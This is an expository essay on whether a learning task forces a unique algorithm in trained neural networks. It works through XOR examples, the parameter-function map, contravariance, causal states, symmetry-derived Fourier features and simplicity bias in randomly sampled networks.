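# Does the structure of a task force a unique learned algorithm? Evidence from gradient descent and random sampling of network parameters

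## What would it mean for a task to force one algorithm?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, researchers take a training set, which is a list of inputs each paired with its right answer, or label, and change the parameters until the network's answers match the labels. They keep back a second list, the test set, to test the network on inputs it wasn't trained on. Generalisation means doing well on the test set.

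Some researchers think that certain tasks constrain their solutions so tightly that any learner that succeeds must have arrived at the same algorithm, meaning the same sequence of internal computations. If they are right, we could learn a good deal about how a network works internally just by studying its task. But much of the evidence concerns which answers networks give and how often, so inferring their algorithms from it takes some care.

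An obvious obstacle to this view is that modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the resulting puzzle. Countless parameter settings bring the training error to zero and only some of them generalise, yet training routinely finds ones that do. Settings that fit the training data but fail to generalise do exist. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) recounts an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in which networks fitted the training images perfectly even when the labels were randomised, with only moderately more computation. A network that can memorise random labels could in principle memorise the true ones too, and give nonsense answers on all other images.

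### Gradient descent, and guess and check

The usual way to find good parameters is gradient descent. It starts from random values and measures the network's error on the training set as a single number, the loss. It then computes which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, moves all of them a small step that way, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation and adds some noise. SGD has many variants, and methods of this kind are called optimisers.

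Guess and check draws every parameter at random from a fixed distribution, tests whether the network fits the training set, and starts again if it doesn't. This is impractical because the expected number of draws rises very fast as the training set grows, but it is a useful comparison with gradient descent because it doesn't use gradients. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the accepted draw is equivalent to a single sample from the original distribution conditioned on fitting the data. They also note that both methods need a distribution over parameters, which guess and check uses to draw its candidates and gradient descent uses to draw its starting point. So "random" has no meaning here until the distribution is specified.

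### Two labels, four functions

Suppose a task has two yes-or-no inputs, *a* and *b*, and one yes-or-no output. The possible input pairs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The training set labels 00 as 0 and 01 as 1, and leaves 10 and 11 unlabeled.

A network's function is its input-output behaviour. In this task four output digits describe a function completely, so there are sixteen possible functions. Four of them fit the labels, so the labels alone don't determine which one the network learns. With more inputs, many more functions can fit. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studied a network with seven binary inputs, which have 128 possible patterns and allow 2<sup>128</sup> functions. Labels for half the patterns would still leave 2<sup>64</sup> functions that fit.

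The parameter-function map in their title assigns to each setting of the parameters the function the network then computes. Many settings can produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. For example, suppose a network has a single unit that outputs 1 when $w_1a + w_2b + c > 0$ and 0 otherwise, with $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The probability of each function then has an exact value, rounded here.

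| Function that fits the two labels | Output on 10 | Output on 11 | Share of all draws | Share of draws that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy *b* | 0 | 1 | 4.8% | 38% |
| *a* or *b* | 1 | 1 | 4.2% | 33% |
| *b* and not *a* | 0 | 0 | 3.5% | 28% |
| exactly one of *a*, *b* (XOR) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The share of all draws is the prior $P(f)$, the probability that a network with random parameters computes the function $f$. One draw in eight fits both labels. Throwing out the other seven and rescaling gives the posterior $P_B(f\mid S)$, the probability of $f$ among the draws that fit the training set $S$. For a function that fits, it is the prior divided by the total prior of everything that fits:

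$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}, \qquad P(S) = \tfrac{1}{8} \text{ here.}$$

No choice of weights and bias makes a single unit compute XOR. Outputting 1 on both 10 and 01 requires $w_1 + c > 0$ and $w_2 + c > 0$, while outputting 0 on 00 requires $c \le 0$. Adding the first two inequalities gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. Since $c \le 0$, it follows that $w_1 + w_2 + c > 0$, so the unit must also output 1 on 11, where XOR is 0.

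The same unit can also be trained by gradient descent, using the standard logistic loss on the sum before the threshold. The weight $w_1$ multiplies *a*, which is 0 in both training examples, so the gradient for $w_1$ is always zero and $w_1$ never changes. If training continues, $w_2$ grows and $c$ falls without limit, so they eventually outweigh the starting value of $w_1$ and the unit copies *b*. The optimiser probability $P_{SGD}(f\mid S)$ is the chance that training by SGD from a random start ends at $f$. With long enough training, this probability is 1 for "copy *b*", compared with a posterior of 0.38. If training instead stops as soon as there are no errors, as it did in most of Mingard and colleagues' runs, random starts produce a mixture of all three functions.

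The example of a unit with three parameters separates three things that could make learners agree. The task, here just two labels, cut the sixteen functions to four. The architecture (the wiring of the network) and the parameter distribution together ruled out XOR and determined the probabilities of the remaining three. The optimiser then reached one of them. This example doesn't show how large networks behave. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with random sampling in large networks and found that the two methods produced a given function with similar probability.

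In real networks, researchers can separate the effects of the task, the architecture and the search method by varying one and holding the others fixed. If networks still learn the same algorithm after a change of optimiser but not after a change of architecture, the architecture is partly responsible for the agreement. Comparing gradient descent with guess and check inside one architecture varies only the search method.

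### Two computations of one function

With a middle layer, the network can compute XOR. A common building block called a ReLU, written relu(z), returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Here are two networks with two middle units each.

- Network A: $h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(a+b)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(a+b-1)$, output $h_1 - 2h_2$.
- Network B: $h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(a-b)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(b-a)$, output $h_1 + h_2$.

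Networks A and B both output 0, 1, 1, 0 on the four inputs, so those outputs can't distinguish them. Network A counts the ones and cancels the result if the count reaches two. Network B has one detector for "*a* without *b*" and one for "*b* without *a*", and adds their outputs.

Interfering with the middle layer can distinguish the two networks. If we run each network on 10 but overwrite $h_1$ with the value it takes on 01, network A still outputs 1, because its $h_1$ is 1 on both inputs. In network B, $h_1$ drops from 1 to 0, and so does the output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) bases its account of when a network implements an algorithm on this kind of test. The two must have the same counterfactual behaviour, meaning that they respond alike when someone sets an intermediate value by hand.

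These two networks compute the same function only on the task's four inputs. At *a* = *b* = ½, which is not one of those inputs, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. The sampling experiments have the same limitation on a larger scale, since Mingard and colleagues record a function as the string of labels a network gives to a fixed list of test inputs. Two networks with identical strings might still label an image outside that list differently.

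### Three claims that tend to run together

"The task forces the solution" can mean at least three things:

1. Output agreement: successful learners give the same answers on inputs they did not train on.
2. Algorithm agreement: they compute those answers by the same algorithm.
3. Search independence: the result does not depend on how one searched for the parameters.

Two networks that do equally well on the test set but label particular inputs differently would refute output agreement. Equal accuracy doesn't establish agreement, because two networks that each get 90% right can disagree on as many as a fifth of the inputs. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports a case from financial time series in which test losses were statistically indistinguishable and the optimiser determined which near-optimal function the network learned. That is also evidence against search independence, at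 least for such data. Financial series carry little signal, so many functions predict them about equally well, and a task with exact answers leaves less room for this variation. If "successful" means correct on every possible input, output agreement is true by definition and so provides no evidence about learning.

Two networks that produce the same outputs by different internal workings are evidence against algorithm agreement. *XOR* above gives a pair built by hand, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face) learn several different algorithms. The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compared models that complete sentences such as "John gave the drink to" with the right name. Its score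 runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two models' algorithms can't be distinguished using their internal activations. The score averaged 0.73 within GPT-2 and 0.92 within Pythia, the two model families tested, and 0.13 between them. This fits earlier work that had found different mechanisms in the two families. But GPT-2 and Pythia differ in both architecture and training text, so we can't tell from this result which difference is responsible.

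Search independence fails if changing only the search, while keeping the task, architecture and parameter distribution fixed, changes how often different functions turn up. It failed in this way for the single unit. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu et al., 2025) argues that the choice of optimiser affects both the kind of solution a network reaches and how fast it gets there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that different optimisers can reach different interpolating networks (networks with no errors on the training set) from the same starting point.

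None of the three follows from another without extra premises. Networks A and B have output agreement on the whole task but no algorithm agreement. Search independence doesn't imply output agreement either. If gradient descent and guess-and-check both returned the three functions in proportions of 38, 33 and 28, the choice of search method would make no difference, but two learners would still disagree more often than not.

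### The same algorithm at which level?

Algorithm agreement is also hard to define because "the same algorithm" has no single agreed meaning. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise equivalence relation between programs captures it, and that what counts as the same depends on the purpose. Their leading example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides and keeps the remainder, while the other, closer to what Euclid wrote, subtracts repeatedly. Most mathematicians would call both the Euclidean algorithm, but someone who has to run it on a slow processor has good reason to treat them as two.

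Neural networks can usefully be described at three levels, the finest of which is the weights. In network A, doubling the weights going into $h_1$ and halving the one coming out leaves every output unchanged. Uniqueness fails at this level for trivial reasons like this, and no one seriously defends it.

Networks can also be compared by their internal representations, one level above the weights. These are the patterns of activation that inputs produce in the middle of the network. Researchers usually ignore differences in coordinates when comparing them, for instance by testing whether a linear map turns one network's patterns into the other's. Networks A and B still differ, because A gives 01 and 10 the same pattern and gives 00 and 11 different patterns, while B does the reverse.

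The abstract procedure is the method as one would explain it to a person, such as "count the ones and reject a count of two." It can be described in more or less detail. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They then made 100 network variants of each procedure. On their similarity score, the four sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting procedures. Whether the task has two solutions or six depends on whether procedures that differ only in how they sort or count are treated as different algorithms.

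Matching a network to an abstract procedure also requires a translation between its activations and the procedure's steps, and whether they match depends on which translations are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with unrestricted translations, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm. In its experiments, even language models with random, untrained parameters passed the intervention test perfectly on the name-completion task. Tighter rules can still allow more than one match. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested two candidate procedures on a network trained on XOR, with two middle layers of three units. Both passed the intervention test perfectly, and together they fitted the network's activations in 159 different ways.

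Such small networks can be searched exhaustively, but large ones can't, and the number of rival procedures a large network would match is unknown. Still, showing that a network matches one procedure does not exclude the others. The claim that a task forces one algorithm is about the abstract procedure. Anyone making it needs to state how finely they distinguish procedures and which translations they allow, and to give evidence that the rival procedures fail the test the proposed one passed.

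## Why might a task have only one good algorithm?

Nobody can search a large network for every alternative algorithm, so any reason to expect few or no alternatives must come from the task itself. The simplest reason is a counting argument. Each requirement of a task rules out some candidate solutions, so a task with enough requirements should leave very few.

### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

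Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, used this argument to explain a surprising result about vision. Networks trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories, without any brain recordings, can predict how neurons in the monkey visual system respond to images once researchers fit a linear map between the network's units and the neurons. They argue that the brain and the network had to solve the same hard problem, and that a task has fewer solutions as it gets harder, which they call the contravariance principle.

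A much wider range of networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background than can recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs. Two networks that can do the harder task are therefore more likely to resemble each other, and to resemble a brain that can do it.

Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. The harder task's solutions are then a subset of the easier task's, so the harder task can't have more solutions. They call this principle a tautology, but value it for the practical advice that follows from it. They argue that neuroscientists who want a model of the brain should train it on a realistic task from the start, because a simplified version may have many very different solutions. They say they don't claim that any task has a unique solution.

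A task with fewer solutions doesn't necessarily have more similar ones. Suppose a task has four solutions at positions 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, where distance measures how much two solutions differ. If a harder task removes the ones at 2 and 3, the average distance between two solutions rises from about 4.7 to 9. Because the harder task's solutions are a subset of the original ones, the only guarantee is that the largest distance between any two can't increase. Whether real tasks remove the outlying solutions has to be tested empirically. The answer matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (the proposal that large networks are converging on a shared representation of the world), which relies partly on the same counting argument.

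A task can also specify every output and still allow more than one algorithm. In the task with two yes-or-no inputs, two labels left four possible functions. A third label would leave two, and a fourth would leave one. If the four labels are those of XOR, networks A and B both still qualify, so only a requirement on something other than the outputs could rule one out.

In a footnote, Cao and Yamins suggest one such demand, a limit on the size of the network. They expect their approach to work best when networks are just large enough to solve the task.

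### Turning the principle into theorems

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make the principle precise, relying heavily on size. They compare two networks layer by layer, using two standards of similarity. Two layers align weakly if a linear map plus a constant shift turns the activations of one into those of the other. They align strongly if their units match one to one, apart from rescaling.

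They measure the difficulty of a task by a number $m$. A unit counts as used if its nonlinearity (for a ReLU, the switch at zero) makes a real difference to the next layer on that task. For a given layer, $m$ is the smallest number of used units with which any network of that general design can solve the task to a given accuracy. Their first theorem covers two networks that align weakly at two adjacent layers. In the earlier of those layers, which has $d$ units, the share of units that match one to one is at least

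$$\frac{m}{d}.$$

If a task needs 60 used units and the layer has 100, the theorem guarantees that at least 60% of the layer's units match. If the layer has 1,000 units, it guarantees only 6%. The wider networks might still match much better than that, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

This first theorem assumes weak alignment at both layers. The second assumes weak alignment only at the final layer and derives strong alignment at every earlier layer, working backwards one layer at a time. It requires each layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit is redundant, and it may not hold for exceptional parameter settings that together occupy zero volume. Yamins and Nayebi leave for later work whether trained networks and brains are minimal and whether learning steers parameters towards the exceptional settings.

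Networks A and B compute XOR differently, even though both have the fewest possible middle units. Each has two, and no network with a single ReLU in the middle can compute XOR. The theorem seems not to apply to them because its proof uses the change of slope where a ReLU switches on, and four isolated inputs don't determine a slope. If the task also specified the answers at all the points between those four, A and B could not both be right, since they differ at *a* = *b* = ½. So how much a task constrains its solutions depends on how densely its inputs cover the space, as well as on how hard it is.

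### What every optimal predictor has to remember

For the task of predicting a sequence of symbols from its past, there is a uniqueness theorem about internal states that needs no assumption about architecture. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) treat two pasts as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Each class of equivalent pasts is a causal state. The current causal state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future.

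Suppose that in a sequence of 0s and 1s, every 1 is followed by a 0, and every 0 is followed by a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Only the last symbol affects the probabilities for the next one, so there are exactly two causal states, "just saw a 0" and "just saw a 1".

In the long run, two thirds of the symbols are 0. We can measure both the predictor's uncertainty and its memory in bits, using the entropy $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and $p$ is the probability of each.

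| What the predictor remembers | Average uncertainty about the next symbol | Memory used |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.918 bits | 0 bits |
| the last symbol | 0.667 bits | 0.918 bits |
| the last two symbols | 0.667 bits | 1.585 bits |

A predictor with no memory can only assign a probability of one third to 1 at every step. Remembering the last symbol reduces uncertainty by a quarter of a bit per symbol, and also remembering the symbol before it doesn't reduce uncertainty further.

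Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that this pattern is general. No way of grouping pasts predicts better than the causal states, and none that predicts equally well uses less memory. Any grouping that matches the causal states in both prediction and memory is the same grouping, except possibly for pasts that have probability zero. In statistical terms, the causal states are the unique minimal sufficient statistic, meaning the most compressed summary of the past that loses nothing relevant to the future.

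The lemma behind the uniqueness proof may matter more for neural networks, because it doesn't assume minimality. A grouping that predicts optimally may split a causal state, but it can't put pasts from different causal states in the same group, except in cases of probability zero. The predictor that remembers two symbols splits "just saw a 0" into "00" and "10", and merging those two cases gives back the original pair of states. The task alone therefore implies that a network that predicts this sequence perfectly must keep "just saw a 0" apart from "just saw a 1", even if it remembers far more than it needs to. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, a survey of the field, describes any other optimal predictor as a disguised version of the causal states.

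The causal states determine which pasts an optimal predictor must distinguish, but not how it does so. One network could store a single digit and update it at each step, while another could store nothing and look back at the previous symbol to make each prediction. Both networks distinguish the same two causal states. The states constrain the procedure less when they are harder to compute. If the future depends on a running total modulo 113, an optimal predictor has to distinguish 113 remainders, but the theorem doesn't restrict how it adds.

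"Optimal" is also a strict condition here, because it covers futures of every length. In the repeating sequence 001001001…, predicting only the next symbol takes two groups of pasts, those followed by 0 and those followed by 1. Predicting the whole future takes three groups, one for each position in the cycle. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are known exactly and stay the same over time. It applies in full only to perfect predictors. A network allowed to lose a quarter of a bit per symbol on the first sequence doesn't need to remember anything.

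### Deriving weights from a symmetry

Some tasks have a symmetry, meaning that changing the input in a certain way leaves the right answer unchanged. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) use this symmetry to explain why wave-like patterns, called Fourier features, appear in many learning systems, including image classifiers, the visual cortex of several mammals, and networks trained on modular addition.

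The symmetries of a task form a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. The rotations of a ring of $d$ positions by whole steps form one such group. A network is invariant to the group if none of these transformations changes its output.

A single unit is enough to show the core of the argument. The unit takes as input a ring of complex numbers $x_0, \dots, x_{d-1}$ and outputs $|\sum_g w_g x_g|^2$, where $w_g$ is a complex weight for position $g$ and the weights are not all zero. Suppose that rotating the ring by one step never changes this output.

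1. Rotating the input one way has the same effect as rotating the weights the other way. So the rotated weights compute the same function as the original ones.
2. For a unit of this form, two sets of weights compute the same function only if one equals the other multiplied by some complex number $u$ of size 1. So $w_{g+1} = u\,w_g$ all the way around the ring.
3. After $d$ steps we are back where we started, so $u^d = 1$. That makes $u = e^{2\pi i k/d}$ for some whole number $k$, and therefore

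$$w_g = w_0\, e^{2\pi i k g/d}.$$

These weights are a wave that completes $k$ cycles around the ring. With four positions, the only weights consistent with the symmetry, up to an overall factor, are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, *i*, −1, −*i*), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −*i*, −1, *i*). The wave form follows from the symmetry and was not assumed in advance.

Marchetti and colleagues prove a version for every finite group. When the order of transformations matters, as with rotations and reflections of a polygon, matrices replace the complex numbers. If the weights are also orthonormal up to scale (equal in length and at right angles), the network contains the group's full Fourier transform. They also show that if a network is nearly invariant and its weights are nearly orthonormal, within stated bounds, one can recover how the group's transformations combine from the weights.

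The conclusion depends mostly on step 2. The general theorem assumes that if two weight settings of the same size compute the same function, then each unit's weights in one are a length-preserving transformation of its weights in the other. Marchetti and colleagues call this assumption unitary symmetries. It is close to assuming uniqueness, because it means the function almost determines the weights.

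A simple network can break this assumption. It has $d$ units that each read a single position of the ring, and it outputs the sum of their squared sizes, $\sum_g |x_g|^2$. Rotating the ring doesn't change the total, so the network is invariant, but each unit's weights are a single spike. Replacing the spikes with the $d$ different waves, suitably scaled, gives exactly the same total for every input. The weights can therefore be spikes or waves even though the symmetry is perfect and the function is fixed. The theorem covers some real architectures, including single layers of simple threshold-like units and a design called spectral networks, but Marchetti and colleagues claim it for ordinary deep networks only "to an extent".

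Even where the theorem applies, it does not fully determine the algorithm. Without the orthonormality condition, two networks can use waves of different frequencies. We also cannot infer how later layers combine waves just from knowing that a layer contains them. The symmetry argument is therefore a good reason to look for Fourier features in a network trained on a symmetric task, but a much weaker reason to expect every such network to use them in the same way.

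### Two ways to sort a list

Sorting a list is a task with exact answers, and at least two standard algorithms solve it quite differently. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Heapsort first arranges the items in a tree where no item is larger than the one above it. It then removes the top item, which is the largest, repairs the tree, and repeats.

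For a list of $n$ items, both take a number of steps proportional to $n \log n$ in the worst case. No method that works by comparing pairs of items can improve on that by more than a constant factor. So both are good if "good" means correct and as fast as possible in this sense.

Making the sorting task harder doesn't help to choose between merge sort and heapsort. Any program that sorts lists of up to a thousand items also sorts lists of up to ten, so the longer task is harder by Cao and Yamins's definition. It rules out a program that has only stored the answers for short lists, but both algorithms remain because they work at any length. The counting argument is therefore much better at separating general procedures from memorised answers than at separating one general procedure from another.

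At a coarse enough level, merge sort and heapsort count as the same algorithm, since both put the items in order. But if the algorithm is unique only at that level, we learn nothing about a network except that it sorts.

Additional requirements can determine whether merge sort or heapsort is the better choice. In its usual form, merge sort needs spare memory as long as the list itself, while heapsort rearranges the items in place, so heapsort is better when memory is scarce. But merge sort keeps items with equal values in their original order, which standard heapsort does not. Someone sorting an alphabetical list of customers by city would therefore choose merge sort to keep the customers within each city in alphabetical order.

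### What "good" has to specify

Shalizi and Crutchfield note that anyone applying Occam's razor must first specify the job to be done and what "more" and "less" mean. We need to specify the same things before claiming that a task has one good algorithm.

The first criterion for a good algorithm is accuracy, but we must specify which inputs it has to get right and how close to perfect it has to be. The second is size, which could mean the number of units, weights or bits of memory, and the smallest solution by one measure may not be the smallest by another. The third is time, which could mean the total number of operations or, for a network, the number of layers, since operations within a layer can run in parallel. For classifiers, another criterion is the margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. A theorem about modular addition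 relies on maximising this margin.

The best predictor can depend on how we weigh uncertainty against memory. For the sequence with no two 1s in a row, suppose we score each predictor by its uncertainty per symbol plus a penalty for each bit of memory. If the penalty is below about 0.27, the predictor that remembers the last symbol has the best score of the three in the table. Above that, the predictor that remembers nothing scores best. Every penalty except the one where they tie gives a unique winner among the three, but the task alone doesn't set the penalty.

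Even if we specify exactly how to rank solutions, trained networks may not favour the ones that rank best. Overparameterised networks can also implement solutions that no sensible ranking would favour. For instance, we can put networks A and B side by side, with four middle units in all, and output half of A's answer plus half of B's. The combined network computes XOR correctly on all four inputs while running both procedures at once. Mixing the two answers in any other proportion also works, so there is a continuous range of zero-error networks that use both algorithms rather than one. A preference for fewer units would rule out all these mixtures but still leave A and B tied.

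A training loss that measures only the fit to the labels does not reward economical solutions, and neither does guess and check. If networks found in these ways still tend to be economical, something other than the labels must make such solutions more likely. In guess and check, that can only be the architecture together with the distribution of the random parameters.

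## What do networks with randomly drawn parameters compute?

Drawing a network's parameters at random can make some functions much more likely than others. The single unit from the two-label example computes "always 0" in 27.7% of draws, "always 1" in another 27.7%, and "*a* and *b*" in only 1.5%. If the sixteen functions were equally likely, each would turn up in 6.25% of draws.

These percentages are values of the prior $P(f)$. To define it for any network, write $\theta$ for the full list of parameters, $p(\theta)$ for the density of the distribution we draw them from, and $f_\theta$ for the function the network then computes. The prior is

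$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]$ is 1 where the network computes $f$ and 0 elsewhere. The integral is therefore the total probability of the parameter settings that compute $f$, which is the volume of $f$ in parameter space under the distribution $p$. For a small network, we can estimate it by drawing many settings from $p$ and calculating the fraction that compute $f$.

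### Counting the functions of a small network

Valle Pérez and colleagues randomly drew parameters for their network with seven binary inputs and two middle layers of 40 ReLUs each. They wrote each function the network computed as a string of 128 digits, one for each input pattern. They drew from several Gaussian and uniform distributions, ten billion times for one and ten million times for each of the others.

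The network can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ functions. If they were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly produce ten billion different functions. Instead, some functions came up again and again, and the choice of distribution made very little difference. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank $r$ was close to

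$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

This formula predicts that about 1.1% of draws produce the most common function and about 0.011% produce the hundredth most common. If it holds for all $2^{128}$ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. But ten billion draws can't measure probabilities much below one in ten billion, so about thirty of those orders are extrapolation.

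Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the complexity of the common functions to find out what they shared. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string, but no general method can compute it. They instead used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces that have not appeared before, so regular strings have few pieces. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the measure as the number of pieces, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. For 128 digits that logarithm is 7. The string 010101… has three pieces (0, then 1, then the rest, which only repeats the beginning), so its complexity is 21. A special rule gives a constant string a complexity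 of 7.

All the high-probability functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with other measures of simplicity, such as the size of a function's smallest logical formula. This tendency to give simple functions far more probability than complex ones is called simplicity bias.

### Why a common function must be simple

Dingle and colleagues had already derived a reason to expect this pattern in any rule that turns random inputs into discrete outputs. They tested the prediction on systems including RNA folding and a model of the daily biological clock. In a neural network, the random inputs are the parameters and the output is the function the network computes.

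Suppose a function turns up once in every 1,000 draws. At most 1,000 functions can be that common. We could therefore identify this one with an instruction such as "rank the functions of this architecture by probability and take number 412". The rank needs at most ten binary digits, and the rest of the instruction is the same for every function. So the function has a short description, however intricate it looks. In general, a function with probability $P(f)$ has a description of about $\log_2 \frac{1}{P(f)}$ binary digits plus a constant. A function with no short description must therefore have a low probability:

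$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}.$$

Here $K(f)$ is an estimate of the function's complexity, such as the Lempel–Ziv measure. The positive constant $a$ sets how fast the upper limit falls as complexity rises. If $a = 1$, each extra unit of complexity halves the limit. The constant $b$ raises or lowers the whole limit and includes contributions such as the fixed part of the instruction. Both constants depend on the architecture and the complexity measure but not on $f$. Dingle and colleagues estimate $a$ as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, divided by the highest complexity among them, and take $b$ to be about 0 by default. The sign $\lesssim$ means the bound is approximate, because $K(f)$ only estimates the true Kolmogorov complexity and some of the constant terms are unknown.

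The bound does not guarantee any bias, because a completely unbiased network also satisfies it. Suppose a network has $N$ possible functions, each with probability $1/N$. With the default estimates of $a$ and $b$, the upper limit is $1/N$ for the most complex functions and higher for all the others, so no function exceeds it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument predicts the form of a bias without proving that there is one, and their evidence that networks are biased comes from the counts.

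A simple function can also be rare, since the bound sets no lower limit on how often a function appears. XOR has a short formula, yet a single unit never computes it.

A rule can strongly favour some outputs without favouring simple ones. Dingle and colleagues multiplied strings of 32 binary digits by a fixed 32-by-32 table of random +1s and −1s and recorded whether each resulting number was negative. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounted for more than half of the inputs, but an output's probability was unrelated to its complexity. The derivation of simplicity bias assumes that the rule is simple compared with its outputs, and a table of 1,024 random entries is not. When they built the table by repeatedly shifting one simple row, simplicity bias appeared. A network's architecture usually has a short description, even with millions of parameters, because the parameters are inputs to the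 rule, not part of it.

### An exact result for one unit

For one very simple network, there is a proof that the bias exists. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied a perceptron, a single unit like the one above, without the constant $c$ (the bias term). It outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its $n$ binary inputs is positive. Let $t$ be the number of input patterns, out of $2^n$, on which it outputs 1. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the sizes and signs of the others, then every value of $t$ from 0 to $2^n - 1$ has probability exactly

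$$P(t) = 2^{-n}.$$

The value $2^n$ is impossible because the pattern of all zeros always gives a sum of zero.

The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. For example, a unit with two inputs might have weights of size 2 and 1. If both weights are positive, the unit outputs 1 on three patterns. If the signs are + and −, it outputs 1 on two patterns (10 and 11). If they are − and +, it outputs 1 on one pattern (01), and if both are negative, it outputs 1 on none. Mingard and colleagues show that each choice of signs gives a different $t$ for any sizes and any number of inputs $n$. Since all $2^n$ choices of signs are equally likely, so are all the values of $t$.

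Although each value of $t$ is equally probable, individual functions are not, because the number of functions varies with $t$. With three inputs, the counts are as follows.

| Patterns with output 1 | Functions the perceptron can compute | Total probability | Average probability per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 12.5% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 12.5% | 2.1% |

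The rows for 4 to 7 mirror these. "Always 0" is the only function with $t = 0$, so it accounts for an eighth of the draws, while six functions share the eighth for $t = 3$. The perceptron therefore favours lopsided functions, which give nearly all patterns the same label. With seven inputs, "always 0" has a probability of 1 in 128. If all $2^{128}$ functions were equally likely, its probability would be about $3 \times 10^{-39}$.

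Lopsided functions are simple in at least one sense, since a formula can describe one by listing only the few exceptional patterns. But some simple functions aren't lopsided, such as "copy the first input", which outputs 1 on exactly half the patterns. On its own, a preference for lopsided functions would also be of little use on a task where both labels are equally common. Mingard and colleagues found a further bias among functions with the same $t$, in some cases clearly towards simpler ones. That bias depends on the shape of the weight distribution and was weaker for uniform weights than for Gaussian ones, whereas the result for $t$ holds for any distribution with the required symmetry.

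Restoring the bias term makes a randomly drawn perceptron even more likely to compute a lopsided function. With two inputs and Gaussian parameters, the share of draws that produce one of the two constant functions rises from 25% to 55%. Mingard and colleagues also proved that in infinitely wide networks, each added layer of ReLUs makes lopsided functions more likely.

### Infinitely wide networks

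Counting random draws can estimate a function's probability only if the function turns up repeatedly. If a function is a string of labels for thousands of photographs, two draws will almost never give the same one, so researchers estimate probabilities with the Gaussian-process approximation instead.

In a wide network, the output is a sum of many small contributions, one from each unit in the last middle layer. If the parameters are independent with mean zero, this sum approaches a bell curve as the layers get wider, much as the total of many dice rolls does. The outputs for several inputs also approach a joint bell curve. In the limit, the outputs $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for any fixed list of $n$ inputs have a probability density proportional to

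$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^{T} \Sigma^{-1} y\right),$$

where $\Sigma$ is a table of covariances, which record how strongly the outputs for each pair of inputs vary together. Researchers can compute $\Sigma$ from the architecture and the variances of the parameters without drawing a single network.

Labels come from the signs of these outputs, so a random network tends to give two inputs the same label when the architecture makes their outputs strongly correlated. If the outputs for two photographs have a correlation of 0.9, a random network gives them the same label 86% of the time. The figure is 95% at a correlation of 0.99 and 50% at zero.

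The approximation is exact only for infinitely wide layers. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested it on a network with two middle layers of 784 ReLUs. They drew the parameters at random ten million times and counted how often the network gave each labelling of ten images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The frequencies agreed very closely with those from the Gaussian process. Counting was possible because ten images have only 1,024 two-class labellings, but the test can't show how accurate the approximation is for thousands of images. With that many images, there is also no simple formula for the probability that every output has the right sign, so they used a further approximation, which seemed to overestimate probabilities.

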